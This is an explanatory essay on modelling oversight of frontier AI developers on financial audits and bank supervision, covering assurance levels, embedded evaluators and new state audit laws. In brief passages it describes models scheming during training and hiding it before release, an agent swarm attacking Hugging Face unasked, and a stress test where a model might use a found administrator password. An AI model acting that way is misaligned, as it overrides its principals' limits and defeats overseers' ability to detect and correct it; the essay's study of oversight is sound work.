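# Financial regulation as a model for AI safety regulation: auditors, expertise and the limits of the comparison

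## How company accounts and banks are checked, and how AI companies are

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that every company building the most capable general-purpose AI models (a "frontier developer") should give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

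NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI by the US government's telecommunications policy agency, takes the auditing of company accounts as the obvious comparison. But "financial regulation" can refer to at least three kinds of check: the audit of a company's accounts by an outside firm, the supervision of banks by a government agency, and internal audit, which a company's own staff carry out for its board. The debate over AI often treats the first two as the same thing, though copying the first for AI would create a very different institution from copying the second.

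### Three kinds of check

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts. The company's managers prepare the accounts and remain responsible for them. The auditor looks at the records and controls behind the figures, gathers evidence, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole present the company's finances fairly. Publicly traded US companies must publish audited accounts every year. The company pays the auditor, but under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the general standard for audits of these companies, the auditor's fundamental obligation is to protect investors, and this obligation overrides its relationship with the company's management.

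An auditor cannot order a company to do anything, but it can withhold a clean opinion, state that the accounts break the rules, or, if there is too little evidence, decline to give an opinion or resign. Investors and lenders watch for these actions, so companies have reason to take the threat of them seriously.

An auditor's opinion depends on accounting standards, the agreed rules that companies follow when drawing up their accounts and that auditors use to judge whether those accounts are right. In the United States, a private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's markets regulator, recognises them as authoritative. Without them, the auditor "would have no uniform standard" for judging the accounts, according to the auditing rule in force in 2023, quoted by the Center for Audit Quality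 (CAQ 2023), which represents US audit firms.

Auditors must follow a separate set of rules. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. The board writes auditing standards, registers and inspects audit firms, and can punish them, under the SEC's oversight.

Auditors plan their work to catch material misstatements, meaning those large enough, alone or added together, to change a reader's decision. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2022), SEC staff stressed that auditors must look for material misstatements caused by fraud as well as by error. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

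Assurance is the degree of confidence that an independent check gives people who rely on a claim. A full audit aims for reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute. The auditor must gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an appropriately low level. A review of a company's quarterly figures gives a weaker level, called limited assurance. The accountant mostly questions managers and looks for inconsistent numbers, then reports only that they found nothing to suggest the figures are wrong.

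Either kind of assurance is worth little if the checker has a stake in the result. The PCAOB's independence standard therefore requires an auditor to be capable of impartial judgment and to appear so to a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant circumstances. An auditor who owned shares in the company would fail this test even if the work was honest.

A failing bank can hurt its depositors and other banks as well as its shareholders, so a public agency supervises it continuously on the public's behalf. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, shares this job with other agencies. Their inspectors, called examiners, work on site at the largest banks. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that these resident examiners have access to a bank's internal systems and staff and can order it to change what it does. 凤凰网科技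 (2026) relayed CNBC's report in Chinese in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*. Most of the examiners' findings stay confidential between the agency and the bank, whereas an auditor's opinion on a listed company is public.

Internal auditors are company staff or contractors who examine whether the company's own controls work. They report directly to the board of directors, not to the managers whose work they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the discipline to the 1930s and describes its routine. The head of internal audit identifies the company's main risks and proposes a plan of reviews. Once the board approves it, the auditors carry out the reviews over the following months. Some companies update the plan once a year and others revise it continually. Internal auditors are meant to have unrestricted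 access to company information, which lets them examine the company in more depth and more often than most outsiders can. They have no power over managers except through the board, and outsiders rarely see their reports.

### One figure under all three checks

A bank's loan-loss reserve shows how different these jobs are. Banks expect some borrowers not to repay, so they record an allowance for those losses in advance. Every dollar added to the reserve comes out of that period's profit, so a bank that sets the reserve too low looks more profitable than it is.

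Bank managers have to estimate the allowance for credit losses from past losses, present conditions and reasonable forecasts of the economy. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Policy Statement on Allowances for Credit Losses*, which sets out what US bank regulators expect, makes managers responsible for the estimate and for documenting how they reached it. It also forbids them to adjust the figure just to meet a budget or match the median of similar banks.

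Take an invented bank with $100 billion of loans and a reserve of $2 billion.

The internal auditor would mostly examine the process, asking whether the people who approve loans also help set the reserve, whether anyone tested the forecasting model before the bank relied on it, and who approved the last change to it. The regulators expect a technically competent person, independent of both the lending and the estimate, to validate the process periodically. Internal audit staff, a separate risk unit or an outside contractor may do this. The board has to review any problems the auditors find and make sure managers fix them.

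The outside auditor checks whether $2 billion is a fair figure for the reserve under the accounting standards on the date of the accounts. Suppose the auditor has judged that an error of $100 million would sway an investor in this bank. A data error that moves the reserve by $5 million will not change the audit opinion by itself, though the auditor will add it to any other errors. But if the evidence shows that expected losses are $2.4 billion, the reserve is $400 million short. If that gap arose this year, the year's profit before tax is too high by the same amount. The bank will not get a clean opinion unless its managers correct the shortfall.

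The examiner would look at both the estimate and the loans behind it. According to the Federal Reserve statement, examiners generally assess the credit quality of a bank's assets, its method of estimating losses, the supporting documents and the resulting reserve, and they examine larger and riskier banks more closely. An examiner may well find that a bank has calculated its reserve correctly but is lending recklessly, and can then press it to lend differently. The outside auditor has no such role and gives a clean opinion to a bank that takes bad risks but reports them accurately, although the auditor must add a warning if there is substantial doubt that the bank can stay in business.

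An auditor who checked an AI developer's safety report the way accountants check company accounts could tell outsiders whether the report is accurate, but not whether the developer's models are safe enough to release, unless somebody had first written down what counts as safe enough.

### Who checks AI developers in late 2026

Most of the people able to test frontier models work for the companies that build them (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). The companies' safety teams test models before release, write up the risks and monitor use afterwards. These teams are also growing. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported in December that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into work on alignment (making models behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow (*Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση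 μοντέλων*, 2026).

Staff like these build the safeguards as well as test them, so they are closer to a bank's risk department than to its internal auditors. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about how frontier developers govern themselves. Outside checks then consisted mainly of tests of particular models, along with standard security certificates.

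The best-known outside evaluators are small groups, mostly nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests models for dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, and Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has been reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

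METR has the most access inside an AI company of any outside evaluator. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026) that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within an AI company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI has said that it will embed outside assessors too, and Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the law require them.

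In a separate project that autumn, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data that Anthropic supplied and interviewing employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is useful, and outsiders had no other independent source for this information, but an accountant would not call it an audit opinion, because there was no rule on the pace of progress to check Anthropic against.

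Commercial firms do similar testing. Vals AI builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, for tasks in particular industries. The company Irregular tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, is due to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave as intended. Albert Ziegler leads a team at the security company XBOW that has had early access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. He says the team may find that a model produces nonsense when a request arrives in an odd format, or that an external safety check needs to activate more often.

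Government institutes also test models, but they are not supervisors in the banking sense. Britain's AI Security Institute examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, alongside Apollo Research and the company's own evaluators, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on national security risks, as Hatheway noted in May 2026.

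Some lawmakers want governments to license or recognise private bodies to verify the safety of AI systems or developers, rather than do the testing themselves. These bodies are called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed one law in September 2026 setting standards for these bodies and another creating a public registry of evaluators. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for IVOs.

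All of these outside groups are much smaller than the companies they examine. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October and Vals AI had roughly 30, up from eight at the start of the year, while the leading developers employ thousands. Anthropic still plans to move twice as many people into safety and security work as METR employs. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, up from contributions of $13.6 million in the whole of 2024, but this is less than one percent of the tens of billions the developers have raised. By contrast, each of the four largest accounting networks employs hundreds of thousands of people, not all of them auditors, and is bigger than most of the companies whose accounts it checks.

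*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for grading how much confidence such checks can support. The levels depend largely on how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, the paper placed the best existing practice at the first level, recommended the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and described the top two as not yet feasible. Most outside assessments at the time used only public information and products that anyone could buy. METR now has much greater access than that inside Anthropic, though not to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture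 of the models.

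## The case for auditing AI companies as company accounts are audited

Much of the information an outsider would need to judge an AI model's safety is secret, and some of it should stay secret. A full description of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with a bioweapon would help anyone trying to get around them. Companies handle a similar problem with their accounts by letting an auditor read contracts and payroll records that they will not publish, and investors rely on the auditor's opinion.

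Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to have their safety records audited, as their financial accounts are, and have the most detailed plan for this. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. His dozens of co-authors do not all endorse every claim. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to do some of the auditing themselves.

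In an audit, as they define it, auditors verify the developer's claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The auditors also evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, which may come from the law, industry practice or the company's own policies. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so testing a chatbot that anyone can buy does not count as an audit.

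Advocates of auditing argue that the company deciding whether a model is safe enough also wants to launch it, so its safety staff may come under pressure to approve it in time. They also argue that careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones while spending less, and customers and insurers cannot tell the two apart. A credible audit would let customers and insurers reward the careful developers.

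Brundage and colleagues would have private firms audit AI companies while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors, much as happens in accounting. They doubt that most governments could keep up with the technology or hire and retain enough specialists to do the audits themselves. They also do not want a single institution to hold all the power over AI oversight.

### What the auditors would examine

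The plan has eight design principles. The first lists the risks an audit should cover: deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer did not intend, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except cases that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars.

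Their second principle is that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false picture of the developer. The best-known chatbot may have strong safeguards while employees use an internal model with far wider permissions. A company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe alone may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of software that carries out long chains of actions. A company with a secure public product may store the model so carelessly that a thief could copy it and run it without safeguards.

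Apollo Research wants auditors to examine training as well. In July 2026 it argued that a model may begin to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims, partway through training and then stop showing any sign of it before release. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes Apollo's proposal for outsiders to test intermediate versions of a model, inspect its training data and review the developer's response to warning signs.

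Auditors could do none of this without access, which is another of the principles. They would need internal documents, interviews with staff and versions of the model without its safeguards. Companies worry about leaks, so auditors might do some of the work on company premises or on locked-down computers. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as a financial auditor may refuse to give a clean opinion when evidence is missing.

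Secrecy matters to the auditor too, since a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them. AVERI and Google tested a solution in the summer of 2026, which MINT Research describes. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, inside a sealed section of Google's cloud hardware. Both sides approved the code in advance, then sent in the encrypted model and questions. Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never saw the model's weights (its internal parameters). AVERI graded the answers and reported to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score.

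The pilot worked, with some gaps. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and relied on Google's own services to verify the hardware. The test fitted on one chip, but the largest models would not. Even a perfect version would protect only the model-testing part of an audit. It would not help an auditor find out whether managers had ignored the results.

Because audits of AI companies can quickly go out of date, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors review slow-changing things such as management and safety culture once or twice a year, and look again after a new release or serious incident. Auditors would also use software to watch for daily changes. An audit conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. A financial auditor's opinion on last year's figures does not expire like this, because a company's accounts describe a fixed date or period.

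The remaining principles would be familiar to an accountant. Auditors should be independent experts, and lead auditors should own no shares in the company. All auditors should follow a standard process but choose their own tests, and record enough for another auditor to repeat the work. Their reports should state what they examined, how confident they are and why. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary.

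### Four levels of assurance

An audit can last three weeks or go on for years. The remaining principle, AI Assurance Levels, is meant to show readers which kind a company has had. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as follows, with cost estimates they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What may escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Remote access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information about that model | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
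| 2: moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key models; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
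| 4: very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; checks on the hardware; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a developer announces that it tested whether a new model could help with biological weapons, and that the result was below the developer's own danger threshold.

At the first level, an auditor could run a separate set of tests for a few weeks and report finding no evidence of a dangerous ability. This is useful, but the auditor would be taking the company's word for most other things, including the results of the company's own tests.

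A second-level auditor could repeat a sample of the company's tests, read the records of the release decision and question the people who made it. The auditor would also check that the model on sale was the one the company tested. A reader could then conclude that the company did what it announced, at least in the areas the auditor sampled.

At the third level, auditors would check whether the company had an undisclosed, more dangerous model by tracking its computing power closely enough to rule out hidden training runs above an agreed size. At the fourth, they would assume that the company was actively trying to fool them and would inspect its chips. Brundage and colleagues took this idea from arms control, and think such audits might one day verify compliance with a safety agreement between the United States and China.

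The first two levels may catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues concede that a first-level check would not count as an audit in some other industries. It is closer to the limited review that accountants give quarterly figures. They still recommend the first level as the minimum for frontier AI.

In January 2026 they expected the second level to become practical by the middle of the year, the third possibly in early 2027 and the fourth possibly in late 2027, if large investments began soon. METR's work inside Anthropic now has some features of the second level, but METR's access is too limited for the work to reach the third.

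Cost is a weak objection, because even several million a year would be a small expense for the leading developers. Finding enough qualified people is likely to be harder than paying them.

### What finance lends, and how well it works there

In an appendix on financial auditing, Brundage and colleagues compare the parts of a financial audit to their equivalents in AI. Developers publish a "system card" with each major model, describing its abilities, risks and test results. In the comparison, managers write the system card and an auditor checks it, as with a company's financial statements. The developer's safety and security measures correspond to the internal controls meant to keep a company's books accurate.

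AI auditors would also borrow the financial auditing profession's rules on conflicts of interest, its distinction between honest error and fraud, and its principle that an auditor's duty to the public comes before the duty to the client. These took a long time to develop, and starting from them would save AI auditors some of that time.

Companies and others proposed similar ideas in response to NTIA's consultation. One proposal was that publicly listed companies that build or use AI should assess their controls over AI risk every year and have an auditor attest to the assessment. US public companies already have to assess their controls over financial reporting. NTIA judged that the financial system had been "relatively effective" at providing assurance, despite its critics. PwC, an accounting firm that earns money from audits, went further and called financial reporting the gold standard.

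The best public evidence on audit quality comes from the PCAOB, which inspects a selection of audits each year. In its 2024 inspections, 39 percent of the audits reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, down from 46 percent in 2023. Among the four largest US firms, the rate was 20 percent, down from 26 percent.

These figures are high for a profession with detailed rules and decades of practice. But a deficiency of this kind means the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it, and the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors also choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. However, the figures exclude frauds that auditors missed despite following every rule.

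Inspections of audit firms measure the quality of the auditors' work, and only indirectly whether investors received accurate accounts. They cannot show how many false accounts there would be without audits, which is what someone copying the system would most want to know. Their more practical value as a model for AI is that people outside the audit firms examine audit files and publish the faults they find, which nobody does for AI evaluators.

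Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors. It could accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke their credentials, and it could pay more than a government agency. It might check the quality of an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access and comparing their conclusions. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and audit industries.

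Their appendix also lists warnings. Audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, yet much of the public believes that a clean opinion rules it out. Inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following checklists in ways that risk missing larger problems. The failures at Enron and at the German payments company Wirecard showed how dependence on big clients can distort an auditor's judgment. An AI audit that merely copied financial audit procedures would probably have the same faults.

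### Why companies may not volunteer

In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue that governments should make audits of AI companies compulsory, with professional auditors, fixed standards and public oversight of the auditors. Their main concern is that any voluntary arrangement lets the company avoid bad news.

Researchers who study a company without its invitation are independent, but the company can shut them out. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying they had broken its terms of service. Outside auditors whom a company hires get more access, but may keep their findings narrow and positive in the hope of being hired again.

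Many companies prefer not to hire an auditor. Cathy O'Neil, who founded an algorithm-auditing firm, said that companies' lawyers feared an audit would find a problem they could not fix and deprive them of "plausible deniability". She called this the most common reason she lost an auditing job. A legal duty to be audited would remove that choice. I think this is the best argument for compulsion, because it applies even to companies with nothing obvious to hide.

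Their examples mostly involve systems narrower than frontier models. In one invented case, a regional insurer promises the fairest possible rates, and an auditor submits test applications that differ in the customer's address. People in certain parts of town get higher quotes. The auditor traces this to old data from a time when more young drivers lived there, and has the company correct it. The audit works because everyone involved can say what a fair quote is, whereas it is much harder to say what counts as safe for a general-purpose model.

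Companies could also start with internal auditors, without waiting for a law, as Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, and a board that hears about risk only from the managers running the company may get an overly optimistic view. Internal auditors could tell the board which safety practices were not working and give worried employees somewhere to raise concerns. Schuett conceded that internal auditors also slow work down and can come under the influence of senior managers.

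Gomez and colleagues later worked through the practical choices, including how much of the company to cover, whether to use employees or contractors, and how much secret material to show them.

Farley and Lansang give the example of Amazon, where an internal review in 2015 stopped the company from deploying a résumé-screening system that discriminated against some job applicants. But internal reviewers may choose standards that the system already meets, or publish only the good results. Brundage and colleagues do not regard internal audit as independent enough to reassure outsiders. Internal audit makes most sense as support for an outside audit, much as good bookkeeping makes an accountant's job easier.

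### The first legal duty to have an audit

Illinois will require independent audits of frontier AI developers from 2028 under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Each must also hire an outside auditor every year, starting on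 January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

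The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, and describe any material departures. It must also assess the company's internal controls, explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

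All this is much like a financial audit, including the signature, except for the standards the auditor checks the company against. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that companies will have to prove compliance with their own standards. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company decide how much risk is too much, so a developer could pass by following a lax framework.

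Even so, the audit would make it harder for a company to break its promises. Illinois also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so an auditor's finding could help the attorney general bring a case. According to Levi and colleagues, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small for companies of this size. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped from the state's law during negotiations.

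The European Union relies on outside evaluation of models instead. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but MINT Research notes that developers who sign must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. They don't need outside evaluators if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched and found nobody qualified. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The code is therefore backed by a regulator, but an evaluator's report on a model covers less than an audit of the company would.

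### Licensed private verifiers

A financial auditor applies standards that others have written. AI has few such standards, and one response is to let the checkers develop them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and check that its clients followed them. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed.

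Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition among private regulators would produce better methods faster than a government agency could. But companies might choose the most lenient regulator, and critics compare these regulators to the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The scheme therefore works only if the government can tell good private regulators from bad ones.

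The nonprofit Fathom promoted a voluntary version, built around independent verification organisations (IVOs). The incentive for developers was that passing an IVO's checks would help them defend themselves if someone sued over harm done by their models. Brundage and colleagues are wary of such arrangements and warn that giving broad legal protection in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

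California adopted a much weaker version. Under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, a company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts might count an audit in the company's favour. Auditors can apply to the state for IVO status if they show expertise in assessing AI risks. Once they have it, they must report every year on their methods, funding and any changes in how they are run.

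A companion law, AB 1405, applies more widely. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells audits of AI systems' compliance with California law must register with the state. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who had major responsibility for its subject at the client in the previous 12 months. Their reports must set out the scope, results and limits of the audit, whether the client followed its own safety standards, and how the client should fix any failings. Auditors must keep the reports for at least ten years.

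Neither law requires frontier developers to be audited, so California has so far regulated the auditors of frontier models without guaranteeing them any clients. The state does require audits in a narrower field. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, SB 1119, also signed in September, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent audits of child safety.

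That may change soon. On September 18 Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws. The criteria for IVOs are now due by May 1, 2027, and the register of auditors is due to open by the end of that year. He also asked for advice on going further. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the resulting report, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

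The report, published in November, comes close to Hadfield and Clark's proposed scheme. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set basic safety standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests, assess developers continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical skill.

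These are only recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass them. It returns on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

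## The case for placing examiners inside AI companies, as bank supervisors do

The licensed verifiers in California's November plan would assess AI developers continually. Governments already oversee banks this way, because a bank can take on dangerous risks between annual accounts. AI developers also change quickly. They alter how they train models and use new ones internally before selling them, so an auditor who comes once a year may miss risks that arise between visits.

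In the spring of 2026, two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School compared supervising AI companies to supervising banks. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site that attacks their article, quotes much of the argument. The professors wrote that banks are too complex for written rules alone and too important to leave to the market, and that they change too fast for a single approval to be enough. Banks also tell supervisors things they could never safely publish, they wrote. The professors thought frontier AI developers needed a similar supervisor, perhaps funded by industry fees. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from day-to-day politics.

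The blog's author replied that government employees leak and Chinese spies break into government computers, so letting officials see AI software would make it less secure. Any scheme that gives people deep access has this problem, whether or not they work for a government.

### Amodei's two essays

In the September essay, Amodei mainly argued for slowing down, and he gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had sped up progress. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

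He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A company that slows down loses ground to a rival that only pretends to, so neither has much reason to keep such a promise unless somebody can check that the other is keeping it. The evaluators would confirm that a company followed its own safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. They would also help assess how the company trains its models, which outsiders cannot learn from a finished product.

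Amodei's plan would give evaluators the kind of access bank examiners have, but not their authority. They could investigate and publish, but they would have no legal power to stop a company from training or releasing a model, as 凤凰网科技 noted in its account of CNBC's reporting. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require other developers to do the same.

In November, Amodei outlined a possible law with five elements:

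- duties to assess risk
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- measures to pace the frontier more generally

Embedded evaluators would be especially useful for enforcing the speed limits. A government can test a model that is on sale, but only someone inside the company can easily see how much of its research the company has handed over to AI.

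In June, Amodei wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail to meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic shared a draft bill with a few congressional offices in the autumn. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request.

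Under that arrangement, the evaluator would be closer to an expert witness than to a bank examiner. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the terms were poor, partly because the bill would have overridden many state laws. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he relayed a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the bill also seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block anything.

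### A supervisory agency for AI

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposed a fuller version of the banking model in the *Financial Times*. He would create a supervisory agency with its own examiners, who would be present at the companies from the time a model is being designed. An examiner who arrives just before release can do little about the training data, and by then the company has spent most of the money and wants to launch.

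Hughes's agency would also run stress tests. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve began regularly testing whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession. It publishes each scenario in advance and uses the results to help set how much capital each bank must have to absorb losses. Hughes would keep the scenarios for AI companies secret.

An AI stress test might put an unreleased model in charge of a simulated company's computers and leave an administrator's password where the model could find it. Examiners would record whether the model used the password, whether the developer's monitoring detected this, and how long staff took to cut the model off. A developer that knew the scenario beforehand could train the model to leave that password alone without making it safer in other situations. Secrecy therefore matters more than in a bank stress test, because a bank can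 prepare for a published recession scenario only by becoming better able to survive a similar recession.

It is less clear what an agency should do after a bad result. The Federal Reserve can require a weak bank to hold somewhat more capital and can estimate how much. AI has no equivalent of capital that an agency could raise by a few percent. The agency could delay the model, restrict who may use it or demand closer monitoring. It would need rules, or a great deal of discretion, to choose among these options.

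Hughes would rotate the chief examiners so that none stayed too long with one company. US bank agencies rotate their lead examiners for the same reason.

### METR's arrangement with Anthropic

Nobody has built an agency that places examiners inside AI companies. The closest existing arrangement is the one Anthropic announced with METR on October 15, 2026. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's six embedded evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

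Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because the evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a risk assessment needs them. The six also work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

METR may publish its analysis of risk levels, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. The company can require redactions only within narrow categories that both sides agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

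Other evaluators get less. Reuters described three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object publicly |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review of the August risk report is finished.

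Anthropic justified placing examiners inside AI companies by comparing itself to a bank. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so regulators put examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect.

Bank supervision involves more people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up while also designing their own tests. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable. He is probably right that six people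 cannot cover a frontier developer, but they can choose which part to examine, and a company that cannot predict their choice has to keep the rest in order too.

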